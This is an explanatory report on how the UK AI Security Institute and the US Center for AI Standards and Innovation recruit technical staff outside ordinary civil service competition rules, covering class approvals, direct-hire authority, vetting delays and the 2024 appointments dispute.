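# Hiring freedom and autonomy of specialist technical units in national governments, and how long they last

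## Ordinary civil service rules and the units that seek exceptions

Most democracies fill government jobs through public competition, pay staff on fixed scales, and limit how many people a ministry may employ and how it may spend. A specialist unit is a team of technical experts inside government that works under some exception to those rules. Governments have set up such units to build websites, buy vaccines and, since 2023, test advanced AI systems. The exceptions usually depend on a political sponsor, meaning a minister, head of government or senior official who wants the work done and will argue for special treatment. The host department, which employs the staff and holds the budget, is still accountable for what the unit does.

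The UK government created the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 by making a temporary team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. It is not a regulator. By mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. DSIT was its first host. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and oversees the civil service.

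The Biden administration announced the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency in the Department of Commerce. CAISI tests commercial AI models, mainly for security risks, and works with companies on voluntary standards.

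Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, wrote in its first progress report (2023) that when he arrived in June he found one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience, in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later he counted more than 50 years of collective experience. Total years of experience is a crude measure, since one professor can add a decade or two, and Hogarth gave no headcount. Still, starting with one researcher is striking in a public sector that employs nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals, according to the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025).

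### What the rules guard against

Governments introduced open competition for jobs to curb patronage. PoliticsHome (2024) describes bags of guineas changing hands for posts in early Victorian Britain, and a "patronage secretary" at the Treasury. In 1854 two senior officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, complained that government work attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable" (quoted in Willis, 2019). Their report led to a Civil Service Commission to oversee recruitment on merit, although competitive examination took another 15 years to become the main way in, according to the Civil Service's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015). In the United States, jobs went to political supporters under the "spoils system". Congress passed the Pendleton Act of 1883 to curb this practice, creating the competitive service. It had about 1.2 million federal employees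 in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025).

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, *Selections for appointments to the civil service*, requires British civil servants to be selected "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". Under the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018*, merit means choosing the best available person judged against published criteria, fairness means assessing candidates without bias, and openness means advertising the job publicly so that anyone may apply. Ministers can agree the job description, meet shortlisted candidates and ask a panel to reconsider, which the Institute for Government's *Civil service recruitment* calls unusual. They cannot sit on the panel or add or remove candidates.

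A sponsor who has already found the ideal researcher cannot simply appoint that person. The lawful alternative is an appointment by exception, which the Civil Service Commission may allow where the needs of the civil service justify it, sometimes through a class approval that covers a set number of posts in advance. Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?* reported 234 breaches of the recruitment principles in 2024-25, up from 71 the year before. Unapproved exceptions were among the common breaches. The Commission attributed the increase to a more thorough audit.

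Graded pay has a related purpose, which is to stop managers from rewarding favourites or paying two people very different sums for the same job. The US version, set out in the US Coast Guard's *Merit Principles*, requires equal pay for work of equal value. British practice falls some way short of that because each department sets its own pay bands below the senior grades. The National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) found that the best-paid higher executive officer on the environment department's scale earned £1,601 less than the worst-paid one on the tax authority's, for work that is meant to be broadly equivalent. Central government also limits annual rises, and set the limit at 3.25% for 2025-26. Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026) names "grade inflation", a drift of staff into higher grades, as another big reason why median pay rose, so some staff may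 be getting rises through promotion that the pay limits would otherwise prevent.

Headcount limits are a blunt way to stop managers from taking on long-term pay and pension commitments that nobody has agreed to fund. United States law lets each agency employ only as many people as Congress appropriates money for. In Britain, the pressure to limit headcount comes from ministers watching a salary bill that rose from £11.4 billion in 2013 to £16.6 billion in 2022. President Trump froze most civilian hiring in January 2025, with exceptions that included national security, and then told agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left. FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing* reported about 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires that year, or fewer than one hire for every four departures. The Cabinet Office, AISI's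 new host, has also been shrinking. *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter* (Markson, 2026) reported a fall of 800 posts between September and December 2025.

Spending approval keeps officials from committing public money that the legislature has not voted, or for which no identifiable person will answer. In a UK department, that person is the Accounting Officer, normally the permanent secretary, who is the department's most senior official. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, adds its own controls. Hogarth's taskforce had £100 million and reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, but it was still subject to all these requirements. According to its own report, it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government".

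### One researcher, from vacancy to first day

Suppose a machine-learning researcher at a technology company wants to join a unit in a UK government department, and the unit has no exceptions to the ordinary civil service rules.

The team first needs permission to create the post, which may be refused. In 2023 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had "rationed" digital headcount while they were short of digital skills (Think Digital Partners, *Staffing cuts add to digital skills shortages*, 2023). The usual measure of hiring speed starts at the advertisement, so it leaves out time lost getting permission.

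Before the advertisement appears, the chair of a panel of at least two people must approve the selection criteria, timetable, pay and advertising plan. The panel then assesses every applicant against the same criteria and ranks those who could do the job, and the department must offer the job to the top-ranked candidate. The National Audit Office found an average of 100 calendar days across the main departments from publication to the end of basic checks, and a researcher with another offer may not wait that long.

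The nearest published pay comparison is for cyber security, where a typical central government specialist earns 35% less than a private-sector peer, according to a government report quoted in Think Digital Partners' *Government's plans to address civil service digital skills gap welcomed* (2025). The gap for frontier AI researchers is probably wider. Closing even a 35% gap means raising the government salary by more than half, and a department that wants to pay over 20% above the advertised figure needs the Commission's approval first. The Commission considers whether advertising the higher salary would have drawn a wider and better field. For a large rise it quite likely would have, so the department has to get the figure right at the start, within its pay bands. Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2023* (2023) describes an informal cap pegged to the prime minister's salary,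 and a five-year search for a government chief digital officer. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) reports that 37% of government digital recruitment campaigns failed.

A researcher who accepts may still need security vetting. Only five of 16 departments could give the National Audit Office comparable data. In those five, vetting took an average of 59 days for a Security Check, the middle level of clearance, and 171 days for Developed Vetting, the highest. If vetting begins when the basic checks end, the researcher would start work 159 days after the advertisement with a Security Check, or 271 days (about nine months) with Developed Vetting.

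Things have improved since those bad years. In *Civil Servants*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Georgia Gould (2024) gave median hiring times of 25 to 69 days for grades below the senior civil service, without defining when the clock starts or stops. The vetting service aims to finish 85% of Security Checks within 25 days and 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95. It had missed these targets since 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. In *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, another minister, Dan Jarvis (2025), told Parliament that the service now meets them all. Asked the same week for actual averages, Jarvis (2025), in *Vetting*, gave none. If hiring took 69 days, the slowest of the newer medians, and clearance then arrived on target, the wait would be about three months for a Security Check and a little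 over five for Developed Vetting. Recruitment and vetting services are both due to move into a new OneGov Delivery Agency under the July 2026 reorganisation, which could change these times again.

The merit rule causes less of the delay than its critics tend to assume. The Commission's principles do not prescribe a single process or require an interview. In the National Audit Office's figures, the fastest department took 84 days and the slowest took 122, under the same statute. A better-run personnel office could save some of the time that a unit hopes to save through exceptions.

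US federal agencies have more steps to complete before they advertise a job. Since an executive order of October 2025, a strategic hiring committee in each agency has had to approve every vacancy. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the central personnel agency, tells agency leaders in its *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) to plan their hiring at the start of the fiscal year and revisit the plan each quarter. The agency then analyses the job and posts it on a federal website. In 2025 the administration added four essay questions to most announcements, including one about how the applicant would advance the President's executive orders. Staff check eligibility, score applicants on a technical or similar assessment and pass those above a cut-off to the hiring manager, with preference for military veterans. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency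 Priority Goals* give an average time to hire of 101 days in fiscal 2024 and a target of 80.

A security clearance adds several months to hiring at Secret level and can add more than a year at the highest level, according to the Institute for Law & AI's report *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Clearances are generally open only to citizens, which excludes a good part of the AI workforce in America. Company shares and options can create conflicts of interest, and a researcher may not want to sell them for a short government job. The same report describes CAISI and similar teams as small and overextended. It also finds that expedited routes, which avoid the ordinary competition, routinely take three to six months. That is no quicker than OPM's average for all hiring, though the two figures may not count the same things. The comparison suggests that waiving competition removes only part of the wait.

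### Four freedoms, and where a unit sits in law

AISI describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government". Phrases like that run together four freedoms, each in the gift of different people:

- **Whom to appoint.** In Britain the Civil Service Commission guards this. In the United States, Congress and OPM can relax the rules, for instance through direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip rating, ranking and veterans' preference.
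- **What to pay.** This depends on departmental pay scales and the central limits on them.
- **How to spend.** The Treasury and the Accounting Officer control this in Britain. The Frontier AI Taskforce took as its model the Vaccine Taskforce, a pandemic unit known for how fast it could commit money.
- **What to work on and publish.** Ministers and the host department decide how much of this to leave to the unit.

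A unit's hiring freedom is its control over appointments and pay, and its operational autonomy is its control over money, priorities and publication. A unit can easily have some of these powers without the others. A unit that can appoint without a competition but must keep to the pay scale can choose a researcher quickly and then lose them over salary. Another might be able to offer a large allowance but still have to hire whoever the panel ranks first. Scientists hired on excellent terms may still need approval from outside the unit to buy computing time, or to release a finding that embarrasses a company the government is courting.

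The freedoms a unit can have also depend on its legal status. A team in a department has no legal existence of its own, and its staff are the department's civil servants. An executive agency, in the British sense, has its own chief executive and more room to manage itself but remains legally part of its department. A legislature creates a statutory body by passing an act, and normally has to pass another to abolish it. An institute hosted by a university or research organisation receives government money under a grant or contract, while the host employs the staff on its own terms. RAND and MITRE do much the same when they run research centres for the US government.

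In Britain, the important distinction for hiring is between executive agencies and statutory bodies. The National Audit Office counts employees of departments and executive agencies as civil servants, but not employees of non-departmental public bodies, which include most statutory bodies. The merit requirement in the 2010 Act covers civil service appointments, so a body outside the civil service can set its own recruitment rules, though ministers may still control its budget and pay.

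### Three ways to last

A unit's organisation, its exceptions to ordinary rules and its technical capacity can last for different lengths of time. The organisation survives if a recognisable body continues the work, even under a different name or host. The exceptions survive if the unit can still hire, pay, spend or publish in ways that ordinary teams cannot. The technical capacity survives if the unit still employs enough people who can do the specialist work, which for AISI means testing frontier models.

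AISI has so far survived a change of name and the loss of its first host department, but this doesn't show that its hiring freedom and autonomy will last. Commenting on the break-up of DSIT, the Institute for Government warned that moving responsibilities around would bring more uncertainty and a loss of focus, and researchers with outside offers may respond to uncertainty by leaving. Exceptions can also expire without a reorganisation. In Britain, a fixed-term appointment made by exception needs the Commission's approval to go beyond two years, so a unit that relies on such appointments needs approval for each person it wants to keep longer.

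## Recruiting without open competition in the United Kingdom

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires open competition for most civil service jobs. Section 10, in *Part 1 The civil service*, exempts heads of diplomatic missions, ministers' special advisers, and anyone whose selection the Civil Service Commission excepts through its Recruitment Principles. Only the last exemption can cover an AI researcher, so a specialist unit that wants to hire one without open competition has to use the Principles.

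According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, section 12 allows the Commission to except an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if it lets the civil service join an employment initiative that the government has asked major employers to support. AISI relies on the first ground, and the Commission itself interprets the broad word "needs". The Commission also writes the Principles, and it can revise them without a new act after consulting the Minister for the Civil Service, who is the Prime Minister.

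### The exceptions a technical unit can use

The current Principles date from April 2018 and contain ten exceptions. Several deal with employment schemes or with transfers of staff between public bodies. These four are the likeliest ways to bring in a researcher from outside:

| Exception | When a department may use it | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporary appointment | An urgent need or a short role makes full competition impracticable or disproportionate | Two years |
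| 3. Secondment | Someone comes on loan from an outside employer | Two years |
| 4. Highly specialist skills | The civil service lacks the skills, and a full competition would probably not find anyone suitable in time | Two years |
| 5. Former civil servant | Someone who first won a post in open competition returns within five years, at the same grade or lower | None: the post can be permanent |

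Exception 4, which allows appointments without open competition for highly specialist skills, seems well suited to hiring AI researchers, though it arose from a different shortage. Civil Service World's *Departments to get new freedoms on 'highly specialist' appointments* reported the proposal when MPs were criticising the Brexit department's plans for finding staff. Departments rarely ask the Civil Service Commission for this exception. Of the 461 requests for exceptions the Commission considered in 2024-25, five cited highly specialist skills, 180 were for temporary appointments and 227 were for secondments (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

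The choice of exception matters because each has its own test. Exception 1 requires that the need be urgent or the role short. The temporary appointee need not have any special skill, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024). All the AISI appointments named in the Commission's list for mid-2025 came under Exception 1. Urgency was easy to argue in 2024, when AISI was new, but it gets harder to argue each year because the government meant the institute to be permanent.

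Temporary researchers also have no easy way to become permanent. Exception 10 lets a department convert some temporary staff without an open competition, but those hired under Exception 1 qualify only if they are in the most junior administrative and industrial grades. Anyone more senior has to win a competition or get the Commission to agree to a longer term, which affects how large a unit can grow.

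Departments can grant many exceptions themselves. They need the Commission's prior approval in four situations:

- The job is at director level (Senior Civil Service Pay Band 2) or above, or pays at least the minimum salary for that band.
- The appointment by exception will last more than two years in total.
- The department wants to extend or vary a director-level appointment that the Commission has already approved.
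- The same person had another appointment by exception within the previous 12 months.

The salary rule affects AISI more than most teams. *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, by the Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, put the threshold at £97,000 in 2024, up from £88,000 in 2018. AISI's job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, offers packages of roughly £65,000 to £145,000, consisting of a base salary and a technical allowance. Three of its five pay levels start above £97,000, so a software engineer who manages nobody can need the same approval as the director of a large division.

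### How AISI got its class approval

In 2024 AISI went to the Civil Service Commission because hiring was too slow. The main public account of what followed is the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). It says the people AISI wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields and were used to getting from application to onboarding in one week. The Commission gives no source for that figure, which may describe the fastest firms better than typical ones. But even if the norm were a month, government would be much slower, since the average department took 100 days just to get from advertising a job to completing basic checks.

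DSIT, which hosted AISI at the time, argued in its business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal, and that the roles needed AI skills it could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission accepted that these circumstances made a fair and open competition difficult.

An ordinary exception would have let AISI skip the competition, but DSIT would still have had to ask the Commission to approve each of the better-paid hires individually. Researchers weighing other offers would have had to wait for the Commission's answer.

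In a class approval, the Commission agrees to a set number of exceptions for a certain kind of work before the department has identified anyone. The department can then fill those posts without going back each time. A bulk approval instead covers a group of people whose names the Commission already has. The Commission describes both as rare.

AISI's class approval began as a pilot for a small number of people. The Commission set "guardrails" on the type of role and on how AISI recruited, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission's account does not give the full conditions or the number of posts. In AISI's general hiring process for technical roles, applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and sit two to four interviews, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. AISI tailors the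 process to each role and candidate. An ordinary competition leaves little room for that, because the department must follow its published process for every candidate, with narrow exceptions for disability and genuine difficulties.

Under a class approval, the department must also report the details of each appointee to the Commission at regular intervals. The Commission was satisfied with how AISI used the pilot, expanded it, and then increased DSIT's allowance of exceptions. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology adviser, says the process lets AISI compete for people whom employers around the world want to hire. That may well be right, but Leung works for the unit that benefited, and the Commission was describing its own success. Neither gave a figure for how long AISI now takes to hire someone.

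Hiring probably takes more than a week for many candidates, because a class approval does not shorten the coding tests and interviews. New staff must also pass a criminal record check and basic security checks before AISI can appoint them, and some roles need full vetting. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, which is valuable in this field. But a Security Check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting usually requires ten, so a researcher who has just moved from California could join the institute and still be unable to do some of its work.

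The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations, which it did not name in its account of AISI. It issued ten class approvals in 2024-25. One let the Ministry of Defence bring Australians into Britain's nuclear submarine programme for up to five years, and another let the Central Digital and Data Office take digital specialists on secondment. These arrangements depart less from normal practice than AISI's, because secondees have an employer to go back to, whereas AISI hires people directly into government jobs.

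### How many people AISI hires this way

The best evidence is the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which covers April to September 2025 and lists 33 appointments, 15 of them at AISI. All 15 are temporary 24-month appointments, and they include a head of testing, a head of alignment (research on making AI systems act as their designers intend), several engineers and a chief information security officer. The other 18 are all secondments, 12 of them short placements for lawyers at the competition regulator. Six of the AISI entries are dated late October, after the period ended, so 15 is not quite a half-yearly rate, but it is still a lot for a unit with just over 100 technical staff.

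The true number is probably higher. The list leaves out people whose names the government withholds and staff below the director-level salary threshold, whom DSIT could usually appoint on its own authority. DSIT's *Response* (2024), an answer to a freedom of information request, reports 16 appointments by exception in July and August 2024, nearly all at middle or junior grades. DSIT called this a typical number and said that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at AISI, but did not specify how many.

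AISI's share of all appointments by exception therefore cannot be calculated from the published figures. The civil service made 4,498 such appointments in 2024-25, down from 6,977 the year before, but total recruitment fell just as steeply, so exceptions stayed at about 7% of appointments. The Commission's own caseload has hardly changed. Owen (2025), in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, reported 442 cases between January and November 2025, compared with 453 in the same months of 2024.

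The Commission seldom refuses a request. In 2024-25 it approved 421 of the 461 requests as submitted, approved 32 in part and rejected eight. It rejected none of the 126 requests for new appointments at director level or pay, but it cut back 12 of them, which can mean approving a shorter term. The low refusal rate does not show how strict the Commission is, because it encourages departments to talk to it early and some weak cases may never become formal requests.

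### What the Commission can take back

The Commission calls AISI's arrangement "earned autonomy". AISI earned it by reporting properly and keeping to the conditions, and could lose it if it stopped doing so. The 2010 Act doesn't entitle any unit to a class approval. The Commission grants one when it sees a compelling business need, and can presumably reduce it or decline to renew it if the need fades, even if the unit has done nothing wrong.

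If AISI lost the class approval, its host department could still hire by exception. It could appoint people below the salary threshold for up to two years and ask the Commission about the others one at a time. Hiring would be slower, mostly for the highest-paid researchers, who are also the most likely to have other offers. People already in post would presumably serve out their terms.

If a department handles exceptions badly, the Civil Service Commission can audit it, require prior approval for exceptions that the department would normally grant itself, and ultimately withdraw its delegated authority. The Commission also grades breaches of the Principles as technical, serious or fundamental. A fundamental breach means wilful or egregious disregard of the rules, and leads to an immediate audit and a letter to the head of the department. The Commission found none in 2024-25, but in June 2026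 it announced one at the Home Office, where special advisers had become involved in a recruitment campaign.

These powers apply to departments, so AISI depends partly on its host's record. The Commission's 2024-25 audits rated DSIT "fair" and gave the Cabinet Office, AISI's host since July 2026, the lower rating of "needs improvement". That rating came before AISI arrived and covers the whole department's recruitment, so it is weak evidence about how the Cabinet Office will treat AISI. But the Commission increased an allowance that belonged to DSIT, and the Cabinet Office presumably has to take it over or obtain its own. The Cabinet Office also sponsors the Commission, although the Commission is independent by law.

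### The 2024 appointments dispute

The same rules that let AISI hire engineers caused a political row in summer 2024. After winning the July general election, Labour moved several digital teams into DSIT. PublicTechnology's *New digital centre of government prioritises value of data* (2024) reported that DSIT had recruited Emily Middleton from the consultancy Public Digital as a director general to help build the new digital centre. Director general is one of the most senior civil service grades. A Civil Service Commissioner must chair any competition for a job at that level, but DSIT filled this one by exception, without open competition.

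Henry Newman, a former Conservative special adviser, objected to Middleton's political connections in *Did the Civil Service Commission know about Emily Middleton's "political activity"* (2024). He wrote that Middleton had worked for Labour Together, a think tank aligned with Labour. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, had also received a donation worth more than £65,000 to cover Middleton's work for him in opposition. Middleton then took a senior post in Kyle's department. Newman asked whether the Commission had known about these connections when it approved the appointment.

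The government gave two different accounts of the legal basis. The junior minister Feryal Clark (2024), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, told Parliament on 2 August that the Commission had given approval under Exception 4, for highly specialist skills. A later answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Emily Middleton*, gave Exception 1 and cited both an immediate need and specialist skills. The difference matters somewhat because Exception 1 can rest on urgency alone, and a new government can call almost any of its priorities urgent. Exception 4 depends on whether a competition would find someone suitable in time.

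A year later, Clark (2025) replied in *Emily Middleton* that DSIT had given the Commission Middleton's full employment history, including a CV that mentioned a secondment from Public Digital. Clark did not mention the donation. DSIT released its request form and the approval emails after a freedom of information request.

Middleton was appointed under the same power that was used to recruit for AISI. DSIT's *Response* to another information request lists Middleton and technical staff at AISI in the same table of appointments by exception. DSIT published Middleton's name but withheld those of staff below the senior civil service.

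### What the Commission's review covered

At the end of August 2024 the Commission wrote to all 70 organisations it regulates to ask about their recent exceptions, and it published its review in November. Departments had made 550 appointments by exception on their own authority in July and August, about half the number expected from earlier years, so the new government had not brought a general surge. The Commission was "largely satisfied" with how departments handled them and found two technical breaches, both in record-keeping at the Foreign Office.

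The Commission also found that some departments gave people the full two years without explaining why they could not run a competition sooner. A few justified exceptions by citing tight budgets or headcount limits, which the Commission considered unlikely to be relevant. But budget limits can be hard to separate from valid reasons for an exception. One of the Commission's own examples is the appointment of a systems engineer, an expert in running untrusted code safely, whom a department could not recruit normally because it could not match industry pay.

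The review could not settle the argument about Middleton, because it covered only exceptions that departments had granted themselves. Appointments at director general level need the Commission's approval, so they fell outside the review, as did AISI's better-paid hires. The Commission also relied on what departments told it and did not reopen any individual decision. It carried out the review too early to catch the most common kind of breach, in which a department extends an appointment without permission.

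The Commission's audit and risk committee separately examined how the Commission handled the requests it received. The Commission then rewrote its request forms, and since October 2024 it has published its director-level approvals monthly instead of annually. It also made six recommendations to departments, including better records, clearer reasons and approval by more than one person. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026), 52% of departments had carried out the recommendations in full by March 2026 and the rest in part.

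### Patronage and the Commission's answer

Critics worry that exceptions bring back the patronage that open competition was meant to end, and the rules give some grounds for this. People who have worked for a party or given it money can become civil servants, and the Commission leaves background checks to the department. In an open competition, the panel must satisfy itself that a politically active candidate understands the duty to be impartial, and must record how it did so. The Principles require no such panel for an appointment by exception. Middleton had worked for the minister of the department responsible for Middleton's checks.

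People who lose out have little recourse either. The Principles let the Commission accept complaints only about competitions. A researcher who would have applied for a job at AISI, but didn't hear of it until someone else had been appointed without a competition, cannot complain to the Commission.

Owen replies that the Commission helped AISI by applying the Principles flexibly, "not by lowering standards". The Commission can reject an exception or attach conditions to it. It monitors how departments use exceptions and publishes the senior appointments made through them. Everyone appointed this way must also follow the Civil Service Code, including its duty of impartiality.

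For AISI, the conditions are the most convincing part of this, because a minister would struggle to get an unqualified friend through several technical interviews run by specialists. But interviews can show only that a candidate is good enough. The merit rule requires the best available person, and nobody can know who that is unless others could apply. AISI does advertise technical jobs, and the Commission wants departments to search as openly as possible even when they use an exception, so the loss of openness may be smaller in practice than in law.

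Monitoring is less reassuring, because the Civil Service Commission checks a sample of exceptions in its audits and said in its 2024 review that it needed more resources to oversee 70 departments fully. Publication helps, but the Commission's *Operational transparency note November 2025* (2025) confirms that appointments under class approvals are published only twice a year. The entries give a name, a job title and a length of term, but not how the department found the person or whom else it considered.

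A class approval may be harder to abuse than a one-off exception like Middleton's. The Commission agrees to the kind of job and the method of assessment before the department has anyone in mind, so a minister cannot easily tailor the case to a friend. The safeguard is weaker when the department fills each post, because the Commission learns the name only after the decision.

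## Direct hiring and term appointments in the United States

Direct-hire authority in the United States still requires jobs to be advertised publicly, but it drops the usual scoring, ranking and veterans' preference. CAISI recruits under this authority, apparently for limited terms. By contrast, AISI's class approval lets its host department fill jobs without an open competition.

### How direct hire works

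The legal basis for direct hiring is section 3304(b)(3) of title 5 of the U.S. Code (*Competitive service; examinations*). Older documents cite it as 3304(a)(3), because Congress renumbered the section in December 2024. It lets an agency disregard sections 3309 to 3318, which contain the usual ranking and preference rules, if the agency has given public notice of the job and OPM has found either a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need.

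The Code of Federal Regulations' *Examining System* (2023) defines both findings. A severe shortage means an agency has trouble finding people with the right skills despite extensive recruitment, longer advertising periods and, where they apply, incentives such as relocation money. A critical hiring need means the agency has to fill jobs because of an emergency, a threat or another unusual event, or to carry out a law, a presidential directive or an "Administration initiative". The second finding should be easier to get for a unit with a powerful sponsor, since a president can create the need by signing a directive.

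In December 2023, OPM used the second finding to authorise direct hiring for AI jobs across the government, in support of President Biden's executive order on AI. The authority lasts until December 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner, according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the hiring authority seems to have remained in force.

Only the head of a department or agency, its chief human capital officer or another senior headquarters official can request direct-hire authority, so a small unit cannot apply itself. To show a shortage, the agency must supply evidence for every occupation, grade and location it wants to cover. The evidence might include the number of vacancies, the results of earlier recruitment campaigns and candidates' reasons for turning jobs down. OPM can also find that a shortage exists without a request.

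Since 2019 the heads of most large departments have been able to make either finding for IT jobs themselves, provided they notify OPM within ten working days. These appointments last between one and four years, and the department can extend them by up to four more. Nobody may serve more than eight years this way.

Once an agency has direct-hire authority, it posts the job on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website, and checks which applicants are qualified. These checks have become stricter. OPM's *Guidance on Use of Hiring Assessments when Utilizing Direct Hire Authority* (2026) tells agencies to assess applicants before passing them to the hiring manager, and not to rely only on applicants' self-ratings. A coding exercise, a structured interview or a structured review of résumés would be enough.

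The hiring manager can then choose anyone who qualifies, but federal employees who lost their jobs in a reorganisation still have priority if the agency rates them well qualified. The new employee normally serves a year's probation.

Direct hiring gives outsiders a better chance than a British appointment by exception, because they can see the job and apply. It protects them less after they apply, because a manager who prefers a friend to a stronger applicant doesn't have to justify going against a ranking, as long as the friend meets the minimum standard.

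OPM reviews each direct-hire authority periodically. It must end or change an authority when the shortage or need has passed, and it can withdraw one that an agency has misused. An agency must also tell OPM if it starts finding enough qualified people for jobs on the shortage list, so a very successful recruitment drive could weaken the legal case for keeping the authority.

### NIST's long-running shortage

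CAISI's vacancy notices cite a severe shortage of candidates at NIST, its host, rather than the government-wide AI hiring authority. NIST has had its own personnel system since 1987, and Congress made that system permanent in 1996.

OPM agreed in 1987, and again in 1997, that NIST had a shortage in every scientific and engineering occupation from pay band III upwards (Federal Register, 2011). (NIST groups jobs into a few broad pay bands instead of the usual federal grades.) In January 2011 NIST began a one-year pilot of direct hire for these and some other jobs (Nextgov, *NIST Looks to Speed Hiring*, 2011). It made the authority permanent in August 2012. The permanent version excluded IT management jobs (NIST, *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)*).

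NIST added those jobs in April 2019, according to the Federal Register notice *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2019). The notice covered mission-critical jobs in general and did not mention AI. But CAISI classes many of its AI researchers as IT specialists, so without that amendment it would have needed another authority to hire them directly.

CAISI therefore inherited this freedom from NIST, which had it more than four years before the AI institute existed. CAISI's authority seems more secure than AISI's because it comes from a permanent personnel system and doesn't depend on any president's interest in AI. NIST's director can change the system's procedures, as long as the change doesn't require a new waiver of law or regulation.

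The authority has two weaknesses. First, it belongs to NIST, so if CAISI moved to another agency, it would have to use the government-wide authority or whatever its new host had. Second, a "severe shortage" that covers every senior scientific occupation and began in 1987 stretches the term. OPM's regulation describes a problem that an agency has tried hard to solve and can document job by job. OPM could presumably ask NIST for fresh evidence, and NIST could probably supply it easily for AI researchers, though perhaps less easily for some of its other occupations.

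### A CAISI vacancy from 2026

On 3 February 2026 NIST advertised for a member of technical staff on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, which measures what American and foreign AI models can do. A copy of the listing, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), gives a closing date of 23 February and a salary of $121,785 to $197,200.

The grade is ZP-2210-IV/V. "ZP" is NIST's scientific and engineering career path, 2210 is the federal code for IT management, and IV and V are pay bands. For band IV, CAISI asked for a year of specialised experience equivalent to GS-12 on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. Applicants had to show from that experience that they understood machine learning or software engineering, had done some technical AI research or built software, and had worked in a team. Band V required a year of experience equivalent to GS-14, including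 leading technical teams.

Applicants also had to show attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. Unpaid work counted as experience, but a degree, even a doctorate, could not substitute for it. A self-taught engineer with a good record could therefore qualify.

NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé. Applicants must include the dates and weekly hours of each relevant job in those pages, or they may get no credit for it. An academic who submits a long list of publications could fail because the qualifying year of experience appears on page three. The administration's four essay questions were optional and unscored, but applicants who answered them, including those applying for jobs evaluating AI models, had to certify that they had not used an AI model.

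Under direct hire, NIST's personnel office passes everyone who meets the minimum qualifications to the hiring official. NIST can use the same pool of applicants to fill similar posts. Direct hire does not remove NIST's qualification standards or assessments, according to a separate NIST page on hiring paths.

According to the notice, the appointment "may be extended up to four years without further competition". This implies a fixed term, since a permanent appointment would need no extension. Another listing, NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025), describes a similar direct-hire post as temporary.

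OPM lets agencies use direct hire for permanent jobs as well as fixed-term ones, so NIST's use of fixed terms is a choice. An agency can also use direct hire to move someone from a fixed-term post to a permanent one if it gives public notice again. AISI has no equally easy way to keep its senior temporary staff.

Two other CAISI notices from 2026 show that the pool of eligible applicants can vary widely under the same authority. For its Agent Security team, CAISI accepted a background in building AI systems, machine-learning research or cyber security. For a post on its cyber team, it required a degree with substantial computing or mathematics, plus a current Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. Requiring a current clearance avoids a wait that can exceed a year, but it probably rules out most researchers at AI companies. CAISI also employs only US citizens, whereas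 AISI does not limit hiring to citizens of its own country.

Direct hire is not especially fast. The Frontier Assessment job stayed open for 20 days, and an earlier one, in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, for 25 days in December 2025. The Institute for Law & AI left direct hire off its list of the three most promising routes for hiring in a crisis, partly because authorities outside those three may require public posting or specific permission from OPM.

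### Other routes into a US technical unit

Some federal jobs are in the "excepted service", outside the normal competitive system. Under Schedule A, a set of excepted-service authorities, OPM approves categories of job in advance, and agencies can then fill them without the usual competition. The rules vary widely by category. One authority lets an agency with an urgent need hire anyone able to do the work for up to 60 days. Others limit people to 130 days a year.

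The US Digital Service, a team of technologists set up in the White House in 2014, used longer excepted-service terms. Staff typically joined for two years and could extend to four. This suited engineers who wanted to work briefly in government between private-sector jobs, but it also meant the service had to keep replacing experienced people.

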